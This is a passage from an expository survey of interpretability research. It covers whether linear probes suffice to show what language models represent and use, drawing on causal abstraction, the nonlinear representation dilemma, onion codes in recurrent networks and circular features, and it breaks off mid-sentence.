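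The last component of most classifiers and language models multiplies the activations by a matrix and applies a softmax. A linear probe has the same form, so under this principle, probes at the final layer should be linear. Pimentel and colleagues therefore treat Alain and Bengio's argument for linear probes as a special case of their own argument. Earlier in the network, the next component is usually more complicated, and a linear probe may underestimate what that component could extract.

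### What a hidden layer can extract

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) describes the standard block as computing 4d hidden units from d activations, then taking weighted sums of those units to produce d outputs. The hidden units often use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The gated blocks in LLaMA-style models instead compute pairs of weighted sums, pass one of each pair through a similar function called SiLU, and multiply the two together.

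All of these blocks can compute the exclusive-or of two bits in one step with two hidden units. For bits a and b, the difference u = a − b is 0 when the bits match and 1 or −1 when they differ. One hidden unit receives u, the other receives −u, and the block adds their outputs.

| Type of block | Sum of the two hidden units | Bits match | Bits differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = \|u\| | 0 | 1 |
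| GELU | u[Φ(u) − Φ(−u)] | 0 | 0.68 |
| Gated, with SiLU | u²σ(u) + u²σ(−u) = u² | 0 | 1 |

Here Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, and σ is the logistic function. The last row simplifies because σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1. In the GELU block, an output weight of about 1.46 scales 0.68 to 1.

A standard block with 768 inputs has 3,072 hidden units, so it could make many such comparisons at once. By the architectural bottleneck principle, the bare pair (a, b) therefore makes exclusive-or fully available to the next feed-forward block, even though a linear softmax probe can extract no information about it. The next layer's units begin with weighted sums, which is the usual argument for linear probes, but the block combines many units before it passes anything on.

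A linear probe is a good model of a single hidden unit but a poor model of the whole block, because a single unit can do much less. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that an increasing function preserves order. If a unit's output exceeds some level exactly when a feature is present, the weighted sum inside the unit must also exceed some level exactly then, and a linear probe could have used that sum. This argument doesn't strictly cover GELU, which dips slightly below zero before it rises.

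A single neuron in the brain may compute more than a linear decoder can. Ivanova and colleagues note that many computations in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs, are nonlinear, so features may be much more usable than a linear decoder suggests. They ask researchers who study usability to explain exactly why they restrict their probes as they do.

A trained block may also use little of its nonlinear capacity. Whipp fitted the best linear map from each feed-forward block's input to its output in three small language models. On held-out text, the R² of these maps in GPT-2 ranged from 0.996 for the third block to 0.22 for the ninth. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and nonlinear function, yet the second block scored 0.95 in GPT-2 and 0.45 in Pythia-160m. Replacing that block with its linear map raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model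 predicts text, by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia-160m.

A linear reader is a fair approximation of some trained blocks, but we can't tell which ones from the architecture alone. Even a block with a high R² could compute a nonlinear comparison like exclusive-or in a direction with little variance, because R² gives more weight to outputs that vary a lot.

### What an attention head can extract

An attention head decides how much information each position should receive from every other position. If rᵢ is the vector of activations at position i, the head computes

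αᵢⱼ = (Krᵢ)ᵀ(Qrⱼ),

where K and Q are matrices of weights, and then applies a softmax to the scores for each i so that the resulting weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1.

The score multiplies activations at one position by activations at another, which a linear probe can't do. Suppose one word's activations include a number s and another's include a number t, each equal to 1 for plural and −1 for singular. If K and Q pick out these numbers, the score is st, which is 1 when the words match and −1 when they differ. A single head can therefore compute an exclusive-or across two positions and give more weight to words that match.

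Pimentel and colleagues used a probe of this form to look for syntax trees, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Their attentional probe was the size of a normal head, with K and Q trained from scratch. It gave each possible tree a probability proportional to the product of the weights wᵢⱼ on its links. Calculating these probabilities requires the sum of the products over all possible trees. There are too many trees to list, but the matrix-tree theorem gives the sum directly.

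They estimated that English sentences contain on average 31.2 bits of information about their trees. At BERT's best layer, the probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%. At the best layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT, it extracted 25.5 and 27.7 bits. A more restricted probe with K = Q, modelled on an earlier design called the structural probe, extracted only about 23 bits. When K = Q, the score between two words is the same in both directions, so it is harder to tell which word depends on the other.

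The attentional probe did poorly on a transformer with BERT's architecture and random weights, so its success on BERT can't be due only to the probe's own capacity. Training must have put much of the syntax into a form that an attention head could extract.

When Pimentel and colleagues put the actual weights of BERT's attention heads into the same formula, none of the heads produced anything close to a syntax tree. Each head may handle only some grammatical relations. But the probe's score is only an upper limit on what a head extracts, and it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

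### How large a component should be

The principle also doesn't specify how much of the network counts as one component. One hidden unit can extract roughly what a linear probe can, while a feed-forward block can compare bits. The remaining layers together could extract far more, as Choi and colleagues found when they treated the later layers of a speech model as part of the probe. With a large enough component, the principle becomes almost the same as the advice to use the strongest probe.

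Pimentel and colleagues recognise this difficulty. For a family as large as the whole of BERT, they expect the architecture to restrict the probe little, so a poor score would mostly reflect imperfect training. They expect training to work better for smaller families, such as the attention heads in their experiments.

A large probe also brings back the worry that the probe itself did the computation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a language model attached to a frozen image network and trained to write captions. The language model is technically a probe, but nobody would say that the image network had learned to write. Copying a component's architecture shows that the network could do the same computation at that point, but not that it had done so earlier.

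The principle therefore addresses a slightly different question from the one linear probes are meant to answer. If the next block can compute exclusive-or from (a, b), the network could compute exclusive-or but may never have done so. A researcher who wants to know what the network has already computed needs a reader that can compute less than the next component can.

### Probe families that survive a change of coordinates

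*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* uses the network's architecture to choose probes in another way. Two language models can give identical outputs for every input and still have different final activations. If one has final activations h and output matrix Λ, the other could have Gh and ΛG⁻¹ for any invertible matrix G, because ΛG⁻¹Gh = Λh.

The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, no other difference is possible at the final layer. Both models must have d final activations, the first model's activations must span all d dimensions, and both output matrices must have rank d. The argument is short:

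1. Write h* and Λ* for the second model's activations and output matrix. Identical output scores mean that Λ*h* = Λh for every input.
2. Choose d outputs whose rows in Λ are linearly independent. Because the first model's activations span the space, the matching rows of Λ* must be independent too.
3. Keep only those rows, which leaves an invertible square matrix L for the first model and M for the second. Then Mh* = Lh, so h* = M⁻¹Lh.

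The matrix M⁻¹L doesn't depend on the input, so one fixed linear map relates the two models' activations. If the output layers also add constants, the activations can differ by a constant shift, and the relation becomes affine: h* = Gh + c. The paper also proves an approximate version, in which models with nearly equal output scores have activations nearly related by a linear map.

If a probe family could read a property from h but not from Gh + c, it could produce opposite results for two models that behave identically. The paper therefore requires a family to be stable under affine maps, meaning that whenever it contains a function f(h), it also contains f(Gh + c). The family must also be shallow, which the paper defines as consisting of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. Apart from the family containing only zero, the only families of score functions that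 meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

A single activation h shows why polynomials pass. Shifting h² by c gives

(h + c)² = h² + 2ch + c²,

which is still a weighted sum of 1, h and h². Shifting ReLU(h) moves its kink to a new place. A stable family would need a ReLU with a kink at every possible point, and no finite list of functions can produce them all.

Linear probes are polynomials of degree one. Symmetry gives no reason to prefer them to polynomials of degree two, which include the products needed for exclusive-or. In one test, the paper embedded two bits in 64 dimensions by a random affine map and tested whether probes could tell if the bits were equal. Linear probes were right 50.1% of the time and degree-two probes 100%. In another series of artificial tasks, each designed to need a particular degree from 2 to 8, polynomials one degree too low never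 did better than chance.

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of "shallow". A probe with one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units is also stable under affine maps, because its first layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes such probes only because the sum of two of them may need 20 units, so they don't form a family of weighted sums of a fixed list. That seems a weak reason to reject them, since the paper's own best probes fail the same requirement. Each uses a single product of two weighted sums, and the sum of two such probes may need two products.

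These single-product probes achieved the largest gains on subject–verb agreement. The experiment applied 30 linear probes to each subject and each verb, giving 60 scores per pair, and compared ways of combining the scores to predict whether the two words agreed in number. The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

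| Model | Weighted sum | All degree-two terms | Single product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The single product beat the weighted sum by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points. The version with all degree-two terms had 1,891 coefficients and overfitted, scoring almost perfectly on its training data.

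But this gain is little evidence of what the network had computed. The experiment always paired a subject from one sentence with a verb from another, to avoid giving the probes other clues. The network had never processed the two words together, so it couldn't have computed whether they agreed. It had made each word's grammatical number readable, and the degree-two probe compared the two. Stability under affine maps therefore doesn't prevent a probe from computing the answer itself.

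The theorem also covers only the final layer. At earlier layers, the components that follow can undo nonlinear differences as well as affine ones. For example, two networks might both output y, the exclusive-or of two bits a and b, but have different middle activations, (a, b) in one and (a, y) in the other. Each pair determines the other, but no affine map converts (a, b) into (a, y). A linear probe for y fails on the first network and succeeds on the second, although their outputs are identical. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* acknowledges that middle layers may have different symmetries, which could lead to different families of probes.

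### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

A linear probe can fail even when the network stores every feature as a direction. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often combine under the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of fixed directions,

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe direction bᵢ whose dot product with f is always within some tolerance ε of zᵢ.

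A network can store a feature linearly even when only a nonlinear reader can detect it. Suppose a network has a single activation and three features, at most one of which is present at a time, and stores them as f = z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃. The activation is 0 when no feature is present and otherwise 1, 2 or 3, so it identifies the feature. But a linear reader cannot detect the second feature, because no threshold separates 2 from both 1 and 3.

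Real networks may have a similar problem if they store more features than they have activations, an arrangement called superposition. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, and each other active feature j adds zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) to the reading for feature i. This interference builds up as more features become active.

Suppose there are m possible features and at most k are active at once. A nonlinear decoder then needs a number of activations roughly proportional to k log(m/k), by a classical result in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals with few active parts. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) activations if it must work for every combination of k features. For binary features, adding a constant and an increasing activation function to each linear probe doesn't change this growth rate.

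Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active. By their figures, nonlinear decoding needs about 920 activations and linear decoding needs about 20,000, compared with 4,096 in a typical transformer. These figures assume that every unknown constant in the formulas equals 1, so they illustrate the growth rates better than they predict a real model's capacity.

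The quadratic requirement also comes from covering the worst combinations. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that if the feature directions are random, on the order of k log m activations are enough for a linear decoder to work with high probability on any given combination. With a million features, 100 active, a tolerance of ½, no noise and a 1% risk of failure, the formula in Vompa's proof gives about 15,000 activations. The corresponding formula in Garg and colleagues' proof, which covers all combinations, gives about 2.6 million. That is more than one activation per feature, so the worst-case guarantee isn't useful at this size.

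Linear reading can be easier when features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in passages of text. When the networks had few activations, they represented related words with similar directions. The interference between these directions was useful because the presence of "December" helped the networks reconstruct "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if a linear decoder can recover it to a chosen accuracy, and nonlinearly superposed if only a nonlinear decoder can.

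That help depends on features appearing in their usual combinations. As Vompa points out, a reader that relies on these may have trouble with an unusual one, such as "Christmas in July". Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that a linear probe can be perfectly accurate on the combinations in its training data and still fail when the same features appear in new combinations. Held-out examples won't reveal this failure if they contain only familiar combinations.

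## The view that decoding is not enough without evidence of use

A probe built like one of a network's own components shows what information that component could extract, but not whether it does so. Many philosophers hold that a system represents something only if it uses the information, and even a carefully chosen probe cannot show use by itself. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output. But they must still decide which part of the activations to change, which raises much the same problem as choosing a probe.

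### Reading the brain

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the inference that if researchers can decode information from patterns of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. They call this inference the decoder's dictum and find it throughout research that trains classifiers, usually linear ones, to tell from brain recordings what a person is seeing.

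A familiar argument is that a linear decoder approximates what a downstream brain region could read. Some neuroscientists go further and define explicit representation as linear readability.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers, like nonlinear ones, are "informationally greedy". A linear classifier exploits any difference between conditions that a weighted sum can detect, whether or not the brain uses it.

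Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where neurons that respond to lines of the same orientation form columns about 2 mm across. A typical brain scan averages activity over blocks more than 2 mm wide, which should be too coarse to separate the columns, yet linear classifiers can decode from a scan which orientation a person is looking at. The classifiers may use slight unevenness in how the blocks sample the columns. Or they may use signals that don't depend on the columns, such as large-scale biases in V1's map of the visual field or activity caused by the edges of the picture.

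One study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, even though the latter is specialised for it. Most neurons in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. A failure to decode can also mislead. In macaques, scans of some face-processing areas did not reveal whose face the animal was seeing, although recordings from single neurons showed that these areas strongly represent the face's identity.

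Much of this evidence concerns the limits of scanners, which don't apply to artificial networks because researchers can record their activations exactly. Units in the next layer also take weighted sums of these activations, so linear readability is better evidence of usable information in a network than in a brain. But the central objection still applies, because the classifier's weights come from the researcher's training procedure, and no part of the network has to combine the activations in the same way.

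Ritchie and colleagues also consider a link to behaviour too weak to show that the brain uses the decoded information, because an area can contain information that correlates with behaviour without driving it. In one experiment, people had to tell shapes apart. Researchers could decode the shape's category from the lateral occipital complex, a visual area, only on trials where the person answered correctly. Earlier visual areas showed no such difference between correct and incorrect trials. This correlation suggests, but does not show, that only the lateral occipital complex's information guided the answers.

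In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three concepts of representation across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. A state can count as a representation because it carries information, because that information is useful or in a usable format, or because the system uses it. They treat linear decoding as a typical test of the second concept. For instance, a rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a linearly decodable form even though texture is irrelevant to finding the food. They don't claim that the third and strictest concept is the correct one, because different research projects need different concepts.

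### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophers' requirements into conditions that researchers can test on a language model. Harding divides the model at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. The activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

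1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

Harding illustrates why all three matter with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT wrongly classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that BERT has activations that normally indicate parts of speech, that its classifications depend on them, and that they wrongly indicated a verb in this case. A probe's accuracy is evidence about only the first assumption.

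To test for use, Harding proposes an intervention that removes the information about the property and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. Other interventions change or correct what the activations indicate. If BERT accepted the sentence once its activations were changed to indicate that "waltzes" was a noun, that would support the researcher's explanation.

These tests still use probes. To remove information about a property without disturbing anything else, a researcher has to know how the downstream part of the network decodes that information, and Harding uses probes as proxies for this decoding.

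Philosophers disagree about the third condition, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts an almost identical information condition and related conditions on use, but does not require misrepresentation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain why a system succeeds or fails.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, raise a different difficulty, about deciding when a network misrepresents its input. Suppose a network compares pairs of faces correctly, except for one pair of different faces that it treats as the same. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair, but this means preferring a simple algorithm that compares every pair correctly over a slightly longer one that makes an exception for this pair. The longer algorithm describes the network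 more accurately, and by that description the network makes no mistake.

### Becoming readable and being used

Lee and colleagues define a linear representation by both its formation and its use. The formation condition is the usual criterion of linear readability, and the use condition applies only to properties that meet it. To test for use, a researcher specifies an intervention on the activations. The network counts as using the representation if the intervention changes the output in the way a change in the property should.

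The requirement that the output change in the right way matters because setting all the activations to zero would also change the output, but would reveal nothing about any particular property.

Even a very small network can form a representation of a variable without using it. Let y again be the exclusive-or of two bits, a and b. Suppose the activations at some layer are (a, y) and the network outputs only a. A linear probe reads y perfectly, and the network must have computed it, since y isn't linearly readable from the input (a, b). But changing the second activation has no effect on the output, so the network doesn't use y.

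An early test on image classifiers also found a gap between the units that probes identify and the units that the network relies on. Linear probes tend to pick out highly selective units, which respond mainly to one class of image, but earlier studies had found that removing such units reduced performance only slightly, if at all. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) removed groups of units from AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, and found only a weak relationship between the units that probes identified and those whose removal reduced performance. A combination of selectivity and average activity predicted the reduction better. The paper suggests that linear probes are somewhat informative because the units they identify overlap with the ones that matter for performance.

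This is good evidence against treating the units a probe weights most heavily as the important ones. It is weaker evidence against the importance of linear directions, because a direction can span hundreds of units, and removing a few of them may leave most of it intact.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Li and colleagues had already gone beyond decoding when they edited Othello-GPT's activations and changed its predicted moves. The edits showed that the network used information about the board, but they didn't establish how it stored that information.

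Causal abstraction is a more systematic way to run such tests. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be carrying out, written as a set of variables with rules for calculating each one from others. The algorithm fits if changing parts of the network has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables.

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks whether the first pair matches and stores the result as B₁, does the same for the second pair and stores the result as B₂, and then checks whether B₁ equals B₂.

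To test whether some part of a layer plays the role of B₂, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. During the base run, the researcher replaces that part of the activations with its values from the source run and lets the network finish. If the part plays the role of B₂, the output should match what the algorithm gives when B₁ comes from the base and B₂ from the source. The proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output is called interchange intervention accuracy, or intervention accuracy for short.

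Networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and then apply the inverse map to get back to ordinary activations. If the map is a rotation R, the activations after the swap are

h_new = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_base + ΠR h_source].

Here I is the identity matrix, and Π keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. The first term therefore supplies the remaining coordinates from the base run, the second supplies the variable's coordinates from the source run, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. Distributed alignment search adjusts R until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

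In a network trained on the two-pair task, researchers found no groups of individual neurons that matched the algorithm, but they did find a match after applying a rotation. Geiger and colleagues say that the network implements the algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps, in this case linear maps.

Researchers train an alignment map much as they train a probe, so its power matters for the same reason.

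### When any algorithm fits

The two bits show what can go wrong. Suppose a network's middle layer contains (y, b) and the output is y. The network has finished comparing the bits by the middle layer. Now consider an algorithm that merely stores a and b at that point and compares them at the end. It shouldn't fit, but a nonlinear alignment map makes it fit perfectly. Because a is the exclusive-or of y and b, the map can relabel the activations as follows:

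| Activations (y, b) | New coordinates (a, b) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

If the base input has a = 0 and b = 1, its activations are (1, 1), which the map relabels as (0, 1). Replacing a with the value 1 from a source input gives (1, 1), and the inverse map turns this into the activations (0, 1), so the network outputs 0. The algorithm also outputs 0, because it now compares 1 with 1. The outputs match for every other swap too, because the map undoes the network's comparison and the inverse map repeats it.

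No linear map can do this. For a fixed base input, a linear swap makes the network's output depend on a weighted sum of the source's y and b, plus a constant. To match the algorithm, the output would have to depend on the source's a, which is the exclusive-or of y and b, and no threshold on a weighted sum can compute an exclusive-or.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this happens very generally. If the alignment map can be any invertible function at each layer, then any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

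1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, which is also the condition behind the equal-information result.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
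5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The proof uses the fact that there are far more real numbers than inputs. The map first relabels the activations that occur so that each new coordinate alone identifies the whole original vector. Each coordinate then determines the value of every variable the algorithm has calculated so far.

Swapping coordinates between runs creates combinations that no input produces, and the algorithm requires a particular output for each one. Under the third assumption, uncountably many settings of the activations lead to that output, and the inverse map sends the combination to one that isn't already taken. The interventions therefore succeed because the right answers are built into the map in advance. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

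They consider the assumptions reasonable, though not universal. Information can disappear in some layers, for example, and some language models cannot produce every word in their vocabulary as their top prediction. The theorem also proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new ones.

### Experiments on untrained networks

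Sutter and colleagues therefore tested what trained maps could do in practice. They first used the two-pair task and a small network with three layers of 16 units. They compared maps that left the neurons unchanged, linear maps, and nonlinear maps made from invertible neural networks.

With linear maps, intervention accuracy for the two-pair algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier work had found. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. From the linear result alone, a researcher might conclude that the network no longer stored the two intermediate results in the third layer.

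They then tried the same algorithm on networks with random weights. The most complex nonlinear map reached an intervention accuracy of over 80%, although the networks had learned nothing. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached similar accuracy.

They also studied Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of working out who receives something. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the answer using a variable for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. It also matched the trained versions of the two smaller models, though less accurately.

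The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect intervention accuracy at every stage, even before training began. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these untrained networks. In one way the experiments are more worrying than the theorem, because they show that training can find maps that produce the right behaviour even in networks that don't solve the task. The maps also passed an ordinary held-out test, so they hadn't simply memorised their training examples.

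The near-perfect linear match at the end of training supports the view that the trained Pythia model stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The low scores earlier in training are less informative, since a weak map would probably fail on an untrained model however that model stored information. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task.

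Restricting alignment maps to linear functions also differs from using linear probes, because it limits where a variable can be located but not how later layers may read it. Suppose the middle layer copies the bits (a, b), and the rest of the network outputs |a − b|, which equals y. A rotation can make a − b, up to a constant factor, one of the new coordinates. Replacing that coordinate with its value from a source input always makes the network output the source's y, so the intervention succeeds completely. But the network hasn't yet compared the bits at this layer, and a linear softmax probe gets no information about y from it.

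A successful intervention can therefore show that the network uses the activations that determine y without showing that it has already computed y. Lee and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by requiring linear readability as well as use, so their test of use depends on the linear criterion and cannot replace it.

### Generalisation as the test

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem and compare it to an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. The theorem shows that even this causal requirement isn't enough when the mapping is unrestricted.

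Geiger and colleagues still keep a minimal concept of implementation that allows any map. A researcher can use even a very complicated map to control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, and on their view of causation, that is nearly all one can ask for if the only goal is to explain a fixed set of behaviour. But researchers have usually seen only a sample of what a system does, and want to know how it will behave on new inputs or after further training. Geiger and colleagues therefore argue that a good explanation should help predict behaviour beyond the cases used to find it.

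For example, suppose we explain a child's success at the two-pair task with shapes and faces by saying that the child uses the general algorithm. If that is right, and the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the explanation was too broad. An explanation of a network should pass the same kind of test, and it is more likely to if the map picks out parts that function as units in the network.

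Geiger and colleagues cite one study that used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. If the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, an altered version might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They think such results may partly justify the focus on linear maps. But they expect some systems to require more complex maps, and the right restriction to vary between kinds of systems and tasks.

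An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this approach. Their nonlinear map had low intervention accuracy when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Testing on new names exposed a problem that an ordinary held-out test had missed, and it did not require assuming that the model stored information linearly.

Geiger and colleagues also point out that Sutter and colleagues found some of the maps very hard to learn. For an algorithm for the two-pair task that only copies the first object and leaves all the comparing until later, intervention accuracy stayed at about 50%, even with nonlinear maps. But maps for the algorithm that checks both pairs were easy enough to find, even in random networks, so the difficulty of learning a map only partly protects against crediting a network with an algorithm it doesn't use.

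Testing a map on new cases doesn't fully replace restricting which maps are allowed, because the result depends on which new cases the researcher tries. The nonlinear map failed on unfamiliar names, but a map trained on many more names might learn the general rule and work on new names, even when applied to an untrained model. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the model would help show whether this had happened.

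Predictions about what a network does without any intervention are more convincing, because an alignment map can't affect them. An untrained Pythia model fails at the task without intervention, however well its altered activations match the algorithm. But this check can't distinguish between two algorithms that both solve a task the network already performs correctly, unless their outputs differ on inputs outside that task.

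Some wrong maps also generalise perfectly. The map from (y, b) to (a, b) works for all four possible inputs, so no new case could make it fail. It is still wrong, because the network has already compared the bits and the algorithm hasn't. Generalisation is a good test of whether an algorithm helps predict a network's behaviour, but to find out how much of the computation is complete by a given layer, a researcher still has to limit how much of it the map or the probe can do.

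## Can a network use information that no linear probe can read?

Limiting a probe to weighted sums keeps it from computing a property itself, but it may also make the probe miss properties that the network has computed. If a network can store a property in a form that no weighted sum can recover, and use it later, a failed linear probe doesn't show that the network never computed the property. Some small recurrent networks store information this way, but nobody has found an equally clear case in a language model.

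### Storing a sequence by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise a list of up to nine symbols, chosen from 30, and then repeat it. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one symbol at a time and update a single vector of activations after each. When the list ends, that vector is the network's only record of it.

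The smallest networks use the same directions in the vector for every position in the list and store each successive symbol at a smaller scale. For example, suppose a single activation stores two symbols, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either A (+1) or B (−1). If the second symbol is multiplied by 0.4, the factor that Csordás and colleagues use in a toy model, the activation is x₁ + 0.4x₂.

| First symbol | Second symbol | Activation |
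|---|---|---|
| B | B | −1.4 |
| B | A | −0.6 |
| A | B | 0.6 |
| A | A | 1.4 |

A threshold at zero identifies the first symbol, but no single threshold identifies the second, because it alternates between B and A as the activation rises. The best linear classifier gets the second symbol right in three cases out of four. A reader that has identified the first symbol can subtract its contribution and then identify the second. If the activation is 0.6, the first symbol must be A, and subtracting its contribution of 1 leaves −0.4, so the second is B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the reader has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

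Longer lists work too, as long as each symbol has more weight than all later symbols combined. With a scale factor γ, the later symbols add up to less than γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is below 1 whenever γ is below ½.

In the trained networks, gates control how much of each new symbol enters the vector. In the small networks, these gates all close gradually and together, so later symbols enter at smaller scales. When the network repeats the list, each symbol it produces becomes its next input, which determines what it subtracts from the vector.

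Csordás and colleagues tested this account with interventions. They used a form of distributed alignment search for the linear interventions, looking for separate coordinates for each position and then swapping these between two lists. They also tried coordinates for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The magnitude-based intervention replaced one symbol with another by adding the difference between two learned vectors, scaled to suit the position. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent, and the accuracy of probes meant to read the whole list at once.

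| Activations | Task | Linear swap, single symbols | Linear swap, pairs | Magnitude-based edit | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 | 1 | 2 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 1 | 4 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 | 31 | 55 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 | 89 | 98 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 100 |

The evidence for a magnitude code comes from the two smallest network sizes, where the magnitude-based edit works and the linear methods fail. The edit's success alone wouldn't establish such a code, because it also works on the largest networks, which linear probes read almost perfectly. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks with 64 activations without feeding their outputs back in as inputs. In those networks, linear swaps of pairs worked 95% of the time and a linear probe was 89% accurate, so small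 size alone doesn't explain why the linear methods failed. A network cannot peel without that feedback, and these networks learned a linear code instead.

On the smallest networks, the ordinary nonlinear probe did almost as badly as the linear one. A researcher who compared only these two might have concluded that the networks no longer stored the list. But a probe designed to extract one symbol at a time was 92% accurate with 48 activations and 97% accurate with 64.

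In one sense these networks do store symbols linearly, since the activation in the sketch is a weighted sum of the two symbols. But the symbols lack what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility. They point out that linear representation is enough for researchers to change a model's behaviour by moving its activations along directions. That fits the results here, because the successful edit only adds a vector.

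The example is also about memory more than computation, because the network receives each symbol as input and doesn't have to work it out. Its output layer is a linear softmax reader, so each symbol must be linearly readable again by the time the network produces it. In any network with this kind of output layer, a linear probe may be unable to read intermediate results, or the answer at an earlier stage, if they are stored in a nonlinear code, but the final answer must be linearly readable just before the output.

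It is unclear how far the finding extends. An onion code suits a list that the network will read back in order or in reverse, but it doesn't allow access to an arbitrary position. Csordás and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that language models face a similar pressure to compress, because these models handle an enormous number of features with relatively few activations. Recurrent networks don't always use such codes. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes for each position read six-number sequences almost perfectly from simple recurrent networks, but less accurately at some positions from GRUs and LSTMs, a related design.

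### Weekdays and months in a circle

The best-known exceptions in language models are circular representations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around a circle. They also asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143.

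To test whether the models used the circles, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the activations for day k to the point

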